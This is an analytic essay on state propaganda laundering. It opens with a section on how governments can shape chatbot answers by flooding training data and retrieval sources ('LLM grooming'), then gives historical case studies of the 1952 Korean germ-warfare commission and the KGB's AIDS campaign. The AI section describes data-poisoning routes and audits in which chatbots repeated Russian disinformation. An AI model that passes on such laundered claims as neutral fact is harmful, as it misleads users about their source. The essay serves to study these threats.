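# How states pass propaganda through AI systems that appear neutral

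## What it means to launder propaganda, and where it enters an AI answer

Propaganda is communication by or for a state or a cause that aims to shape opinion. It may be true, false or selective. Disinformation, a narrower term, is false information that people spread knowing it is false. Both tend to work better when the audience doesn't know the source, since readers who know that a ministry wrote something will usually take the ministry's interests into account. Information laundering hides the source by passing a claim through intermediaries until the audience no longer sees who first made it. During the Cold War, the key intermediary was often a scientist or a scientific commission. Now it can be a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which is built on a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text).

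Propaganda can be worth laundering even when it makes no false claim. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares Russian and Ukrainian state media on Crimea. A Russian outlet wrote in English that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one wrote that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". Only the Ukrainian wording matches the internationally recognised position, but a fact-checker looking for invented events could miss the difference because it lies in the verb. A chatbot answer that used the Russian verb and dropped the source would present a government's position as plain description.

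Some researchers avoid the word "propaganda" because people also use it to discredit media they dislike. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the term "state-coordinated media" for news text that a government scripts or selects, whichever outlet prints it. "State-controlled media" refers to outlets whose editorial line a government controls, not to independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

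### The comparison with money laundering

Financial crime investigators divide money laundering into placement, layering and integration. In *Online Information Laundering*, Meleshevich and Schafer (2018) applied these terms to Russian activity around the 2016 US election.

Placement gets dirty money into the financial system, often through a shell company with no premises and few assets. The propagandist's equivalent is a website or social media account that hides its owner. New shells attract scrutiny, so launderers also buy "shelf" companies that someone founded years earlier and left to age. The Internet Research Agency, a Kremlin-funded company in St Petersburg, did something similar with "Jenna Abrams", a Twitter persona that dated from 2014. The account posted on many apolitical subjects and gathered followers, and established publications quoted it before Twitter linked it to the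 agency in 2017. To avoid notice, launderers also split large sums into small deposits, such as $100,000 into fifty deposits of $2,000, which is called smurfing. Propagandists likewise spread one story over many small accounts.

In money laundering, layering moves the money between banks and countries until nobody can trace it. Meleshevich and Schafer's example of layering information is the stolen email of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's campaign. On a Russian website, the emails would have looked like an attack or a forgery. US intelligence officials concluded with high confidence that Russian intelligence released them through two invented online personas and, indirectly, through WikiLeaks. Layering can also happen through ordinary quotation. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* estimated how often one outlet runs a quotation because another outlet ran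 it first. When Radio Echo Moscow, which the study treats as independent, ran a quotation after Russian state media had, the state media coverage was the cause in about a quarter of cases.

Integration happens when trusted outlets or many real users start treating the claim as ordinary information. Meleshevich and Schafer say a rumour is then almost impossible to combat, even after someone debunks it, though they do not measure this.

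*Information Laundering in the Nordic-Baltic Region* (Carrasco Rodríguez, 2020) tested the scheme on 32 cases in eight countries, involving 570 actors, for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. The study added that claims, unlike laundered money, change as they travel, through loose translation, misleading headlines and citations that don't support the text, and that some launderers don't know they are laundering. Carrasco Rodríguez calls them accidental actors, outlets that mostly don't carry pro-Kremlin content but occasionally do, for reasons nobody has established. The Danish list includes *Jyllands-Posten*, a large national newspaper.

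The comparison with money laundering has limits. *Toward a new model of money laundering* argues that the three stages grew out of drug cases involving cash and fit few other laundering schemes, so there is no reason to expect every information campaign to follow them in order. A criminal also wants the money back, whereas a state loses nothing by letting others repeat its claim without attribution, and can keep publishing the claim under its own name. This is probably the more common situation with chatbots. The state newspaper openly identifies itself as one, and the claim's origin disappears only in the chatbot's answer.

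### How a chatbot produces an answer

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether Ukraine's president bought a yacht with Western aid. He did not; the story comes from a Russian influence operation. Whether the system's answer repeats the story depends on several steps, most of which happened long before the question was asked.

The developer first collects training data, the text from which the model learns. Much of it comes from web crawls, which are automated copies of many web pages. Common Crawl, the large public one, holds 18 years of copies, according to Princeton SPIA (2026). Developers and researchers then filter out junk and duplicates. FineWeb, one filtered English collection, contains more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

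In the next step, pretraining, the program repeatedly predicts the next token of this text, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) to improve the predictions. The finished model is a set of weights. It can reproduce some passages word for word and has learned which statements usually follow which questions, but it ordinarily keeps no record of which page a sentence came from. If most of the pages about the president and the yacht repeat the false story, the model becomes more likely to generate it.

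The developer then adjusts the model with examples of good answers and ratings of bad ones, a stage called post-training. Developers can also change the instructions and software around a finished model. These adjustments, too, can affect the politics of a model's answers. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged a change that had steered its chatbot, Grok, towards one political topic.

Many chatbots look up web pages when they receive a question and base the answer on them, which is called retrieval. In Li and colleagues' test system, a program turns the question into a long list of numbers, *q*, and each stored article into another, *d*. It then picks the articles with the highest cosine similarity to the question, (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|), which is high when the two texts are about similar things. The formula doesn't take into account who wrote an article or whether it is true.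 Commercial search tools add other signals, such as a site's reputation, but a page that closely matches the question still has an advantage.

Finally, the model writes the answer from the question, any retrieved pages and what it learned in training. It may include links, but an answer based on training alone has no retrieved page to link to.

### The ways in

A state can intervene in this process at several points, which differ in how much control the state needs and how easily anyone can undo the result.

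Text on the open web can end up in a model's training data, so a state can influence the model without access to its developer by publishing a large volume of freely available writing. Governments have long given their writing away, while many commercial publishers have made their pages harder to copy. Waight and colleagues write that training on such text "severs information and opinion from their source". They also note that developers can't easily remove the effect of particular texts from a trained model without damaging its quality.

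Retrieval is a quicker route, because a page published in the morning can shape an answer that afternoon without any retraining. This route is also more visible, since the chatbot may link to the page. A developer who recognises the site can block it.

A government with authority over the developer can influence a model's answers without going through the web. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between bias that a model inherits from its data and restrictions that the state compels companies to impose. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that the region where a company builds a model affects the choice of training text, the supported languages and the moderation rules, so a slanted answer doesn't by itself reveal which of these produced the slant.

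Propaganda can also be laundered after the AI has answered. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that Russian and Chinese state media have quoted chatbot answers to lend credibility to claims that had no other support. Propagandists don't need any influence over the model to do this. Because answers vary with the wording of the question, they can keep asking until they get a useful one, then publish it as the neutral output of a Western AI system.

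### From bots to chatbots

Early research on automated propaganda studied social media rather than AI answers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *What is computational propaganda?* gives the usual definition, from researchers Samuel Woolley and Philip Howard: the use of algorithms, automation and human curation to spread misleading information on purpose over social media. The typical tool was the political bot, an automated account that passes for a person. Woolley, in *Bots and Computational Propaganda*, traces the academic work to studies of suspicious Twitter accounts around 2010, some of which smeared a Senate candidate in Massachusetts. Later researchers catalogued bots that inflated politicians' follower counts, bots that harassed journalists, and "sleeper" bots that sat idle for years before an election. They had much less success showing that any of this changed votes, and Woolley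 wrote that evidence of large effects offline "remains slim".

*IO Factory (2026)*, a study that simulates influence campaigns, describes those bots as repetitive and poor at conversation. Generative AI removed that weakness. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues showed Americans articles by foreign propagandists and articles by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, and could be as persuasive as the propagandists' when a person edited the instructions or picked the best output.

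DC Weekly, a website run by a Russian operation, posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it copied other sites' articles almost word for word. Then it began using GPT-3 to rewrite them with a slant, which came to light because it published some of its instructions to the model by mistake. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 of the site's articles from the months around the switch. Daily output rose 2.4-fold over the site's busier pre-AI period, the range of topics widened, and readers in a survey experiment found the new articles no less persuasive. The researchers concede that something else at the site may have changed that same month.

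More text does not guarantee more readers, though. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a single batch of AI-written posts, some of which drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seems to have mattered more than the writing. In August 2026, the company reported in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to promote a supposed expert institute in Israel. Most of the posts promoting the institute got few views.

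In all these campaigns, AI writes the text, but readers see a news site or a stranger's comment and judge the claim by that. When a reader instead asks a chatbot a question and takes the answer as the chatbot's own, the chatbot is the apparent source, and so it is the intermediary that launders the claim. The yacht story has spread both ways. DC Weekly, which ran AI-written filler, helped launder it to an audience that included members of the US Congress. Later, the news-rating company NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on this family of stories about Ukrainian corruption, and several repeated them as fact and cited Russian propaganda sites.

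### Four tests

Whether a case counts as laundering, and how much it matters, depends on four questions: was it intentional, did the claim reach the AI's answer, was its origin hidden, and did anyone come to believe it more?

Intending to persuade people is different from intending to influence AI models. A government that scripts newspaper articles means to persuade somebody, but it may be thinking only of its own citizens and not of AI. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for publishing text on the web in order to change what models produce. NATO excludes unintentional falsehoods from its definition of information threats, while Waight and colleagues use "laundering" for something they believe has so far been unintentional. Their usage seems more helpful here because the reader of an AI answer is equally unaware of a claim's origin whether or not the laundering was intended. It also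 means that a laundered claim doesn't prove that anyone set out to influence the model.

The usual way to test whether propaganda reaches AI answers is an audit, which puts a fixed set of questions to AI systems and scores their answers. In July 2024, NewsGuard found that ten leading models repeated false stories from a Russian operation 31.75% of the time. NewsGuard also sells AI companies data for blocking such claims. Because it chose questions about stories already known to be false, the result shows that these stories could appear in answers, but not how often ordinary users saw them.

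The origin of a claim is hidden if a reasonably careful reader could not identify it from the answer and its links. A link is enough to reveal the origin when readers know the outlet belongs to a state, but not when it leads to the "Boston Times", a Russian front that looks like a local newspaper.

Belief is the hardest of the four to prove, and researchers often haven't studied it. Carrasco Rodríguez excluded the effect on audiences from the study, and Meleshevich and Schafer call proving impact "an enormous undertaking". The machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume a machine is more objective and precise than a person, is a reason to expect some effect. But the experiments on GPT-3 and DC Weekly can't confirm it, because their participants were judging news articles. A direct test would give one group a claim from a chatbot and another group the same claim from a named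 source, then compare how many in each believe it.

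## The 1952 scientific commission on germ warfare in Korea

In 1952 China and North Korea accused the United States of dropping disease-carrying insects on them. They were at war with the Americans, which gave outsiders a reason to doubt them. Then six scientists from six countries investigated the charge and endorsed it. Nearly all the evidence they saw came from the accusing governments, and some of it was fake.

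### The charge and the search for a judge

The Korean War began in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South. A US-led United Nations force fought for the South, and Chinese troops later joined the North. North Korea first alleged germ warfare in May 1951, saying the Americans had spread smallpox, but the story faded within months. The main campaign began on 22 February 1952, when North Korea accused the Americans of dropping insects carrying plague and cholera from aircraft. China's foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, backed the accusation two days later, and by 8 March he was alleging that 448 American aircraft had taken part. According to *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (Leitenberg, 2016), the subject took up a quarter of Soviet media coverage from mid-March to mid-April.

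Recent history made the accusation plausible. Japan had used biological weapons in China during the Second World War, and the United States had protected the Japanese officers responsible from prosecution in return for their research data. In 1949 the Soviet Union tried some of their subordinates in Khabarovsk, so Soviet officials knew in detail how the Japanese had spread disease. Three years later they accused the Americans of using much the same methods.

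The United States denied the allegations and asked the International Committee of the Red Cross to investigate. The Red Cross wrote to China and North Korea several times, received no direct answer and gave up on 30 April, as Leitenberg recounts in *False Allegations of U.S. Biological Weapons Use during the Korean War*. The two governments also turned down help from the World Health Organization. In July ten members of the UN Security Council voted for a Red Cross inquiry, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. China said it refused because neither the Red Cross nor the World Health Organization was free enough of political influence. But *Deceiving the Deceivers* (Weathersby, 1998) cites Soviet Foreign Ministry files showing that officials in Moscow were looking for legal grounds to keep the Red Cross out before North Korea had asked for advice.

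The accusers still needed somebody to confirm the story, and the World Peace Council, an international body that Moscow controlled, provided the investigators. A team of sympathetic lawyers went first, in March. Then, after an appeal from the head of China's peace committee, the council set up the International Scientific Commission to examine the evidence in both countries.

### The members

The best-known member was Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist and Fellow of the Royal Society who was then beginning a history of Chinese science. *The Courage of Galileo* (Buchanan, 2001) uses Needham's private papers to reconstruct how he got involved. Needham wanted bacteriologists and insect specialists to go, and he approached several in May. The organisers formally invited seven British scientists and informally sounded out ten, but none of them joined. Needham agreed only in mid-June, in Prague,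 after a Chinese physicist pointed out that the commission needed someone who knew Chinese. He wrote to the president of the Royal Society that he would act as a liaison officer, since the subject was outside his competence. At the first session he said he might have no right to sign the report, but ten weeks later he signed it as a full member.

He had not arrived with an open mind. During the Second World War he had run a British scientific mission in China, where he came to admire his Chinese colleagues and, he said, investigated a Japanese germ attack in 1944. In April 1952, two months before he joined the commission, he told a friend that in his "personal opinion" the Americans were experimenting with insects on a large scale.

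Four of the others came from Sweden, France, Italy and Brazil. The Frenchman was an expert in animal husbandry. The sixth, Nikolai Zhukov-Verezhnikov, had been the chief medical expert at the Khabarovsk trial. According to Leitenberg, he was the group's only bacteriologist and a general in Soviet state security, so the person best qualified to question the laboratory evidence worked for one of the accusing governments.

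### What the commission checked

The International Scientific Commission began in Beijing on 23 June by reviewing evidence that China had already released. It spent two weeks in north-east China in July and nine days in North Korea, then returned to China and signed its report on 31 August. The report runs to 665 pages with appendices and presents its case as a series of incidents, such as an anthrax case at K'uan-Tien and a cholera case at Dai-Dong, along with testimony from captured airmen and intelligence agents.

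By Needham's account, the members questioned about 200 scientists and 400 other people. They visited the sites of alleged attacks, but their hosts did not let them see the site of any new attack. A Chinese government commission had already collected the specimens and found the witnesses. Chinese and Korean scholars had supplied two thirds of the material in the appendices. The day after the first session, Mao Zedong cabled Stalin to ask for four more Soviet specialists. Zhukov-Verezhnikov had looked over the Chinese exhibits and wanted help writing the commission's report.

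Needham described meeting the American airmen, who had confessed to dropping germ bombs, as one of the most remarkable experiences of his life. He had not asked to see them alone, because he did not want to hurt their captors' feelings. All the airmen withdrew their confessions after going home. Buchanan notes that many did so under threat of court martial, so both the confessions and the retractions are weak evidence.

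At a press conference, Needham said he was "95–97 per cent" sure of the charge. When asked what proof he had that a sample of plague bacteria had come from a strange swarm of voles, as the Chinese said, he replied, "None. We accepted the word of the Chinese scientists." The Swedish member, Andrea Andreen, told reporters that the delegates had "implicitly believed" the accusations and the evidence.

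### The staged evidence

Wu Zhili ran the health service of the Chinese army in Korea. In *The Bacteriological War of 1952 is a False Alarm*, a memoir that a Chinese magazine published in 2013 after his death, Wu (1997) describes how the germ warfare allegation began. On 29 January 1952 a Chinese unit reported insects on the snow around its trenches and sent in 23 fleas and 33 flies. Wu's laboratory grew no dangerous bacteria from them, and the fleas turned out to be snow fleas, which are harmless and appear on snow every winter. His staff followed up reports of sudden deaths and found only hearsay. When Wu told his commander, Peng Dehuai, that he could find no proof of an attack, Peng accused him of speaking for the enemy. Wu thought he might be executed, but he kept his post and helped to prepare for the scientists' visit that summer.

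According to Wu, the visiting scientists already believed the charge, but the Chinese side could not risk any mistake in the evidence. Two lieutenants had found a mass of fleas in a thatched hut, where fleas commonly breed. The army needed them to say they had found them in the open. One refused, because Chairman Mao had taught him not to lie, but Wu's people persuaded him. The fleas also had to carry plague. Wu's laboratory had no plague bacteria, so he sent a man to the Chinese city of Shenyang, who returned five days later with two sealed tubes. One went to the laboratory's plague expert and the other to North Korea's deputy health minister. The expert also helped the North Koreans prepare a story about a family who found fleas on their water jar and then died of plague. He based it on a real Japanese attack he had investigated in the 1940s.

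Wu also says that Zhukov-Verezhnikov persuaded the others to sign a preliminary conclusion before they entered Korea, in case they died there. Needham later unintentionally confirmed part of this. To prove that the airmen had not swayed him, he revealed that the members had sent home an interim report before entering the war zone, with conclusions "closely similar" to the final ones.

A second set of evidence comes from twelve Soviet documents. The Japanese newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* published extracts from them in January 1998, which Weathersby then translated in full. Most date from the spring of 1953, just after Stalin's death. In one, a former Soviet adviser in North Korea says that he and his colleagues helped to create "false areas of exposure", and that the Koreans wanted cholera bacteria from corpses. Advisers also set off explosions near the scientists to frighten them into leaving.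 The Soviet ambassador, V. N. Razuvaev, describes false plague zones, staged burials and one adviser's proposal to infect condemned prisoners to obtain bacteria. On 2 May 1953 the Soviet government resolved to tell Mao that it had been "misled" and that the accusations were "fictitious". The Soviet Union, China and North Korea had already scaled down the campaign.

Weathersby sets out the weaknesses of these documents. Somebody copied them by hand in a closed archive, so they carry no seals or signatures, and nobody knows how that person chose what to copy. Lavrentii Beria, the security chief, collected the testimony to bring down a rival, and Soviet security officers routinely extracted false statements. The witnesses also disagree. Razuvaev writes that the scientists never came to the North Korean sites, while the adviser describes setting off explosions near the scientists' lodgings. Needham's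 papers show that the scientists did go to North Korea.

Weathersby nevertheless thinks the documents are genuine, because they fit other records and because the Soviet leadership acted on them to its own disadvantage, dismissing its ambassador and insulting its most important ally. She does not believe the claim that Moscow had been deceived, since Stalin's government had supervised the campaign closely. Two agenda records that Leitenberg obtained from a Russian archive in 2016 support her view that the documents are genuine. They confirm that the Soviet leaders discussed the matter on 24 April 1953, the date in the copied papers.

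Wu's memoir is even better support. It is dated four months before the Soviet documents appeared, and it matches them on an odd detail, the city the bacteria came from. Razuvaev says the North Korean health minister failed to get bacteria in Beijing and later got them in Mukden, the old name for Shenyang. Wu also says they came from Shenyang, but he disagrees with Razuvaev about who made the journey.

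Neither source settles who started the campaign or whether its leaders believed the charge at first. Weathersby thinks that Chinese field officers sincerely reported attacks and that Mao carried on after learning they were wrong. Leitenberg suspects a plan from early on. He relies partly on a telegram in which the party's Central Committee, according to the English translation of Wu, said that the enemy "had not carried out" germ warfare. But in Wu's Chinese, the committee said that *even if* the enemy had not done so, the army could use the occasion to improve hygiene, which is not an admission. Wu also writes elsewhere that the leadership did believe the charge, at least at first.

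### The historians who still believe it

Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman, two Canadian historians, defended the charge in a 1998 book and again in their reply to Wu, *False Alarm?* (Endicott and Hagerman, 2016). They start from American documents showing that in December 1951, with the war at a stalemate, the US defence secretary ordered readiness for biological warfare "in the earliest practicable time". Two months later the military chiefs called for a "strong offensive BW capability without delay". Chinese soldiers began reporting insects five weeks after the first order. A Chinese army summary up to the end of March lists 347 drops and sixteen cases of plague or a similar illness. The historians add that the reported objects, such as leaflet bombs and insects, resemble what American laboratories were working on.

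They make little effort to defend the exhibits that Wu calls false. They argue that officials might fake exhibits for visitors even after real attacks, that Wu saw only some of the reports, and that a weapon can fail to cause an epidemic. These points are logically sound. The Nation's *Bioterrorism Hits Home* credited their book with showing that the United States was developing biological weapons for offence while telling the public they were for defence.

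But an order to acquire a weapon quickly does not show that anyone used it, and may mean the weapon was not ready. Leitenberg writes that the only agent the United States had produced by the end of 1951 was wheat rust, which attacks crops and cannot infect people. Its first weapon against humans, which spread brucellosis, came in late 1954, after the war. China and North Korea never accused the United States of using either. An article in War on the Rocks concludes that American forces in the region had neither the ability nor the will to do what the propaganda described. Endicott and Hagerman reply that a covert programme existed alongside the official one, but they concede in their book that the open US archives hold no clear, direct evidence of use.

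The physical evidence is also weak. China claimed 955 germ-warfare flights over its north-east in a single month, yet neither it nor North Korea claimed to have shot down a plane carrying such weapons. In 2002 American and Chinese researchers analysed about 200 anthrax samples from Chinese collections, including some that China had linked to American attacks, and found only local strains. CounterPunch (2021) defended the charge with declassified US intercepts of North Korean and Chinese messages. Such messages can show that soldiers reported attacks, which nobody disputes, but not that the reports were right. Buchanan, who is sympathetic to Needham, considers it "highly improbable" that new evidence will vindicate him.

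### Why checking the evidence did not help

Even perfect laboratory work by the commission would only have confirmed that the bacteria from Shenyang were plague, which they were. The more important question was how the bacteria had got into the fleas, and the scientists had only their hosts' word for that.

In probability theory, how far evidence should change someone's mind depends on how many times more likely the evidence is if the charge is true than if it is false. A plague-infected flea would normally be much more likely if the charge were true. But when the accuser can obtain plague and decides what the visitors see, the flea is about equally likely either way. The visitors should then leave believing roughly what they believed when they came, which in Needham's case was that the charge was true. A hundred more exhibits from the same supplier would not have strengthened the report.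 The same would apply to a chatbot that bases its answer on ten web pages if one government wrote them all.

Needham answered suspicions of fraud by arguing that so many witnesses could not all belong to a "patriotic conspiracy". Wu's account shows that the fraud needed only a few people, to say that fleas found in a hut had been found outside and to fetch some bacteria. The other witnesses could be honest, like the soldiers who reported insects on the snow and had really seen them.

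The commission's result did not depend on whether its scientists were sincere. Wu never knew whether they had seen through the evidence and signed for political reasons or whether he had deceived them, and he regretted his part for decades. Needham's papers suggest that he, at least, was sincere. He wrote that Chinese scientists he had known as excellent men would not turn into scoundrels the day Mao took power. He did not consider that a health director might fear what Peng would do to him if he reported finding nothing.

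In August 1952 a British official warned that a biochemist of Needham's quality would not endorse evidence that was easy to disprove, so whatever he brought home might be convincing. The Labour politician Richard Crossman wrote in September that Needham's signature meant people could not simply dismiss the report. He then met Needham over lunch, heard how the commission had worked, and noted in his diary that he had "seldom heard a worse witness". No one knows how many people the report persuaded. Polls taken before its publication found 18 per cent of western Europeans, and 29 per cent of people in France, undecided about the charge.

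The British government responded by looking for respected intermediaries of its own. The Foreign Office's propaganda department wanted rebuttals to "originate in non-governmental circles, and especially among scientists", which officials could then discreetly publicise. It privately lobbied the Royal Society and briefed journalists. It also gave John Clews access to Needham's wartime dispatches, and he wrote a pamphlet attacking the report. Clews was secretary of the British branch of a CIA-funded cultural organisation. The rebuttals were closer to the truth than the report, but their readers could not see the government's part in them either.

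Needham stood by the findings for the rest of his life. In 1957 the lawyers for three American journalists, on trial partly for publicising the report, asked the commission's members for sworn statements under cross-examination. Two agreed, but Needham then wrote to all the members urging them to refuse, and they did.

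## The Soviet campaign that blamed AIDS on a US laboratory

In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security service, spread the story that American military scientists had made the AIDS virus at Fort Detrick, an army research base in Maryland. The KGB called this an "active measure", the Soviet term for a covert operation to influence politics abroad, including by forgery and disinformation. As with the 1952 germ warfare charge, scientists made the accusation easier to believe. The first was an unnamed American who probably never existed. The most persuasive was a retired East German biologist who seems to have sincerely believed the story.

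### The letter in the *Patriot*

American doctors first described AIDS in 1981, and in May 1983 researchers tied it to a virus, later named HIV. Nobody yet knew where the virus came from. That July the *Patriot*, a small pro-Soviet daily in New Delhi, printed a letter under the headline "AIDS may invade India: Mystery disease caused by US experiments". Geissler and Sprinkle's *Disinformation squared* (2013) relies on a copy with 16 July handwritten on it, while other accounts give 17 July.

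The newspaper described the letter's writer only as a "well-known American scientist and anthropologist" who wanted to remain anonymous. He claimed that US government scientists had collected dangerous viruses in Africa and Latin America, that experts at Fort Detrick had developed a weapon from them, and that the next experiments would take place in Pakistan. Much of the rest of the letter was true. Fort Detrick had developed biological weapons until President Nixon banned the work in 1969, and the CIA had tested drugs on people. The historian Thomas Rid, quoted in East Carolina University's *Operation Denver*, estimates that the letter was about 80 per cent fact and 20 per cent forgery.

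No known document identifies who wrote the letter, and the KGB's foreign intelligence archive remains closed to researchers. The evidence for Soviet authorship is circumstantial but good. The KGB had helped set up the *Patriot* in the 1960s as an outlet for its stories. Thomas Boghardt, a historian writing in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2009), notes that the letter revived a false Soviet charge from the previous year about an American germ laboratory in Lahore. The writer also cited a US Army research magazine that few anthropologists would read, and wrote "virus flu" for "flu virus", a likely slip by a Russian translator.

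The KGB often began a campaign by planting a story abroad, which the Soviet press then reported as foreign news. In this case, the Soviet press took two years to report the story. AIDS was not yet a worry in India, and no other outlet picked up the letter.

### From Moscow to Harare and CBS

On 7 September 1985 the KGB cabled its Bulgarian counterpart to ask for help. It wrote that it wanted to create "a favorable opinion for us abroad" that AIDS came from secret American weapons experiments that had "spun out of control". Christopher Nehring found the cable in an archive in Sofia, and he and fellow historian Douglas Selvage published a translation in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* (2019). The cable is the earliest firm proof of the campaign. As evidence for its claim, the KGB told the Bulgarians that the press of developing countries, "in particular India", had already reported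 the facts. The Indian report was almost certainly a letter that the KGB had written itself.

The public campaign began on 30 October, when the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* published a long article by Valentin Zapevalov, "Panic in the West". Zapevalov described the disease accurately, listed real American experiments from the 1950s and 1960s, and named the *Patriot* as his source for the claim about Fort Detrick. He also claimed that the Americans had tested the virus on Haitians, drug users, gay men and homeless people. To a Soviet reader, the story would have appeared to come from an American scientist by way of an Indian newspaper.

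The story reached a much larger audience in Harare, Zimbabwe, where the Non-Aligned Movement held its summit in early September 1986. The movement's more than 100 member countries, most of them poor, sided with neither superpower. Delegates and journalists received a brochure entitled "AIDS: USA home-made evil, NOT out of AFRICA", which gave no place of publication and contained a study by the East German biologist Jakob Segal and his wife Lilli. Western scientists were arguing, correctly, that HIV had come from African primates, but they had little evidence yet. In The MIT Press Reader's interview *Lessons From Operation “Denver”* (2020), Selvage says that many Africans took this theory as an attempt to blame them for the disease, so they welcomed the claim that it came from America. According to the CIA article, newspapers in 25 African countries carried Segal's claims.

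The *Sunday Express*, a British tabloid, interviewed Segal on 26 October 1986 and became the first major Western outlet to run the story. It reached a national television audience in the United States on 30 March 1987, when Dan Rather, presenter of the CBS Evening News, read a short item based on an Associated Press summary of the Soviet allegations. The item attributed the claim to the Soviets but included no response from the US government, which CBS had not asked for one.

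By late 1987 the story had appeared in more than 200 periodicals in 80 countries. The KGB did not have to place all of these articles, and it noted with pleasure that foreign journalists were picking up the claim unprompted. Soviet propagandists also copied passages from the *New York Native*, a gay magazine that wanted Congress to investigate where AIDS came from. Selvage's 2019 journal article, also titled *Operation “Denver”*, describes a cycle in which the KGB's outlets quoted American conspiracy theorists, who then quoted the KGB's outlets. A reader could then find the claim in several apparently unrelated places and mistake this for independent confirmation.

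### What Segal argued

Jakob Segal was born in St Petersburg in 1911 and grew up in Germany. As a Jew and a communist, he fled to France when the Nazis took power and, by his own account, joined the resistance there. After the war he ran an institute of applied bacteriology at Humboldt University in East Berlin. He was not an AIDS specialist and took up the subject only in retirement.

Jakob Segal wrote his 47-page report, *AIDS: its nature and origin*, with Lilli Segal, also a scientist, and Ronald Dehmlow, a retired colleague. It opens with an accurate account of the disease and of how Western researchers found the virus. The Segals and Dehmlow then claimed that HIV was an artificial combination of two natural viruses, visna, which infects sheep, and HTLV-I, which infects people. They wrote that Fort Detrick had the means to make it because it had run a laboratory of the highest security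 grade since 1977. They supposed that the army tested the virus on prisoners who had volunteered. In their account, the prisoners still looked healthy after six to twelve months because AIDS takes years to develop, so the army decided that the weapon had failed and released them. Many then supposedly went to New York and infected gay men, which would explain the first cases in 1979.

The three conceded that their evidence was circumstantial. They had a laboratory, a date and a city, but the experiment was their own conjecture. They also stressed that New York and San Francisco had reported AIDS before any African country. But doctors may first notice and report a new disease somewhere other than where it began.

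Virologists objected that visna and HTLV-I were too different from HIV for anyone to have spliced them into it. The dates also contradicted the story. In June 1986 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet Union's leading AIDS expert, told a conference in Paris about a girl whose infection Soviet scientists had traced to blood transfusions in 1974, three years before the laboratory at Fort Detrick supposedly opened. The US State Department pointed to findings that the virus had been in humans since at least 1959, before anyone could splice genes.

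Later research has ruled out the theory. Since 1985 scientists have found relatives of HIV in more than 40 species of African primates. HIV-1, which caused the pandemic, descends from a chimpanzee virus. Because the genes of such viruses change at a roughly steady rate, scientists can use the differences between two strains to estimate how long ago they shared an ancestor. Geissler and Sprinkle report that, by this method, the pandemic strain emerged in humans in Cameroon around 1908, with a plausible range of 1884 to 1924. It reached the United States from Haiti around 1969.

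### Why a scientist's name mattered

Few newspaper readers in 1986 could judge whether someone could build HIV from a sheep virus, but they could tell whether the person making the claim was a professor and seemed honest. Segal gave interviews for years, which the anonymous American of 1983 could not do. A *Montreal Gazette* reporter who met Segal in 1992 found him "engaging and well-read" and sympathetic to people with AIDS.

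The KGB and the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, both understood Segal's value. On 3 September 1986 the Stasi promised the Bulgarian secret service "a scientific study and other materials" meant to prove that AIDS came from America. Selvage and Nehring conclude from later talks between the Stasi and the Bulgarians that this was the Segals' study. In a 1987 telegram, the KGB told the Bulgarians that Segal's articles and brochures had "attained great renown", especially in Africa.

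It also helped that Segal's own government kept him at a distance. In September 1986 he asked the East German leadership to support his theory openly. Kurt Hager, the ruling party's chief ideologist, refused. Hager wrote that official East German publications must not print the theory because Segal himself called it a hypothesis, but he let Segal join the health ministry's AIDS group. Segal's interview with the novelist Stefan Heym therefore appeared in February 1987 in *tageszeitung*, an independent left-wing newspaper in West Berlin. One Western academic took East Germany's silence as a sign that doctors, not propagandists, controlled AIDS policy there.

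Boghardt thinks Hager's refusal was a clever way to protect Segal's apparent independence. He also offers a simpler reason, that the East German leader, Erich Honecker, wanted an invitation to Washington. Hager may not have known the details of the campaign. His refusal made Segal look independent regardless of his intent.

### What the historians dispute

Historians agree that the KGB ran the campaign. They disagree about how much the Stasi contributed, and whether either service guided Segal.

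The CIA article gives the Stasi the largest role. Boghardt writes that Stasi officers supplied Segal with much of his material without telling him where it came from, and sent anonymous documents to a best-selling Austrian novelist, who used them. He relies heavily on Günter Bohnsack, a former officer in the Stasi's disinformation department. Some of his account is inference. For instance, two men who said they were US diplomats questioned Segal at home in October 1986, and Boghardt believes they were Stasi officers sent to convince him that he had alarmed Washington. Boghardt argues that the CIA would hardly have taken such a risk in East Berlin, and he cites Bohnsack's memory of overhearing his chief say that the professor needed to be "propped up".

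Selvage and Nehring, who work mainly from documents, also see a Stasi operation, but a smaller one. Selvage limits the Stasi's role in 1985 and 1986 to keeping watch over Segal, helping with the Harare brochure and arranging some of his interviews. The two historians leave open whether the Stasi influenced his research. Wolfgang Mutz, deputy head of the disinformation department, told the Bulgarians that the Stasi had drawn Segal into the subject, but Segal always said that he had started on his own in the summer of 1985. A Stasi officer opened a security file on East German AIDS and genetics researchers on 6 September 1985, one day before the KGB's cable. The timing is suggestive, but the file's stated purpose was to protect the scientists from foreign spies, and its contents are lost.

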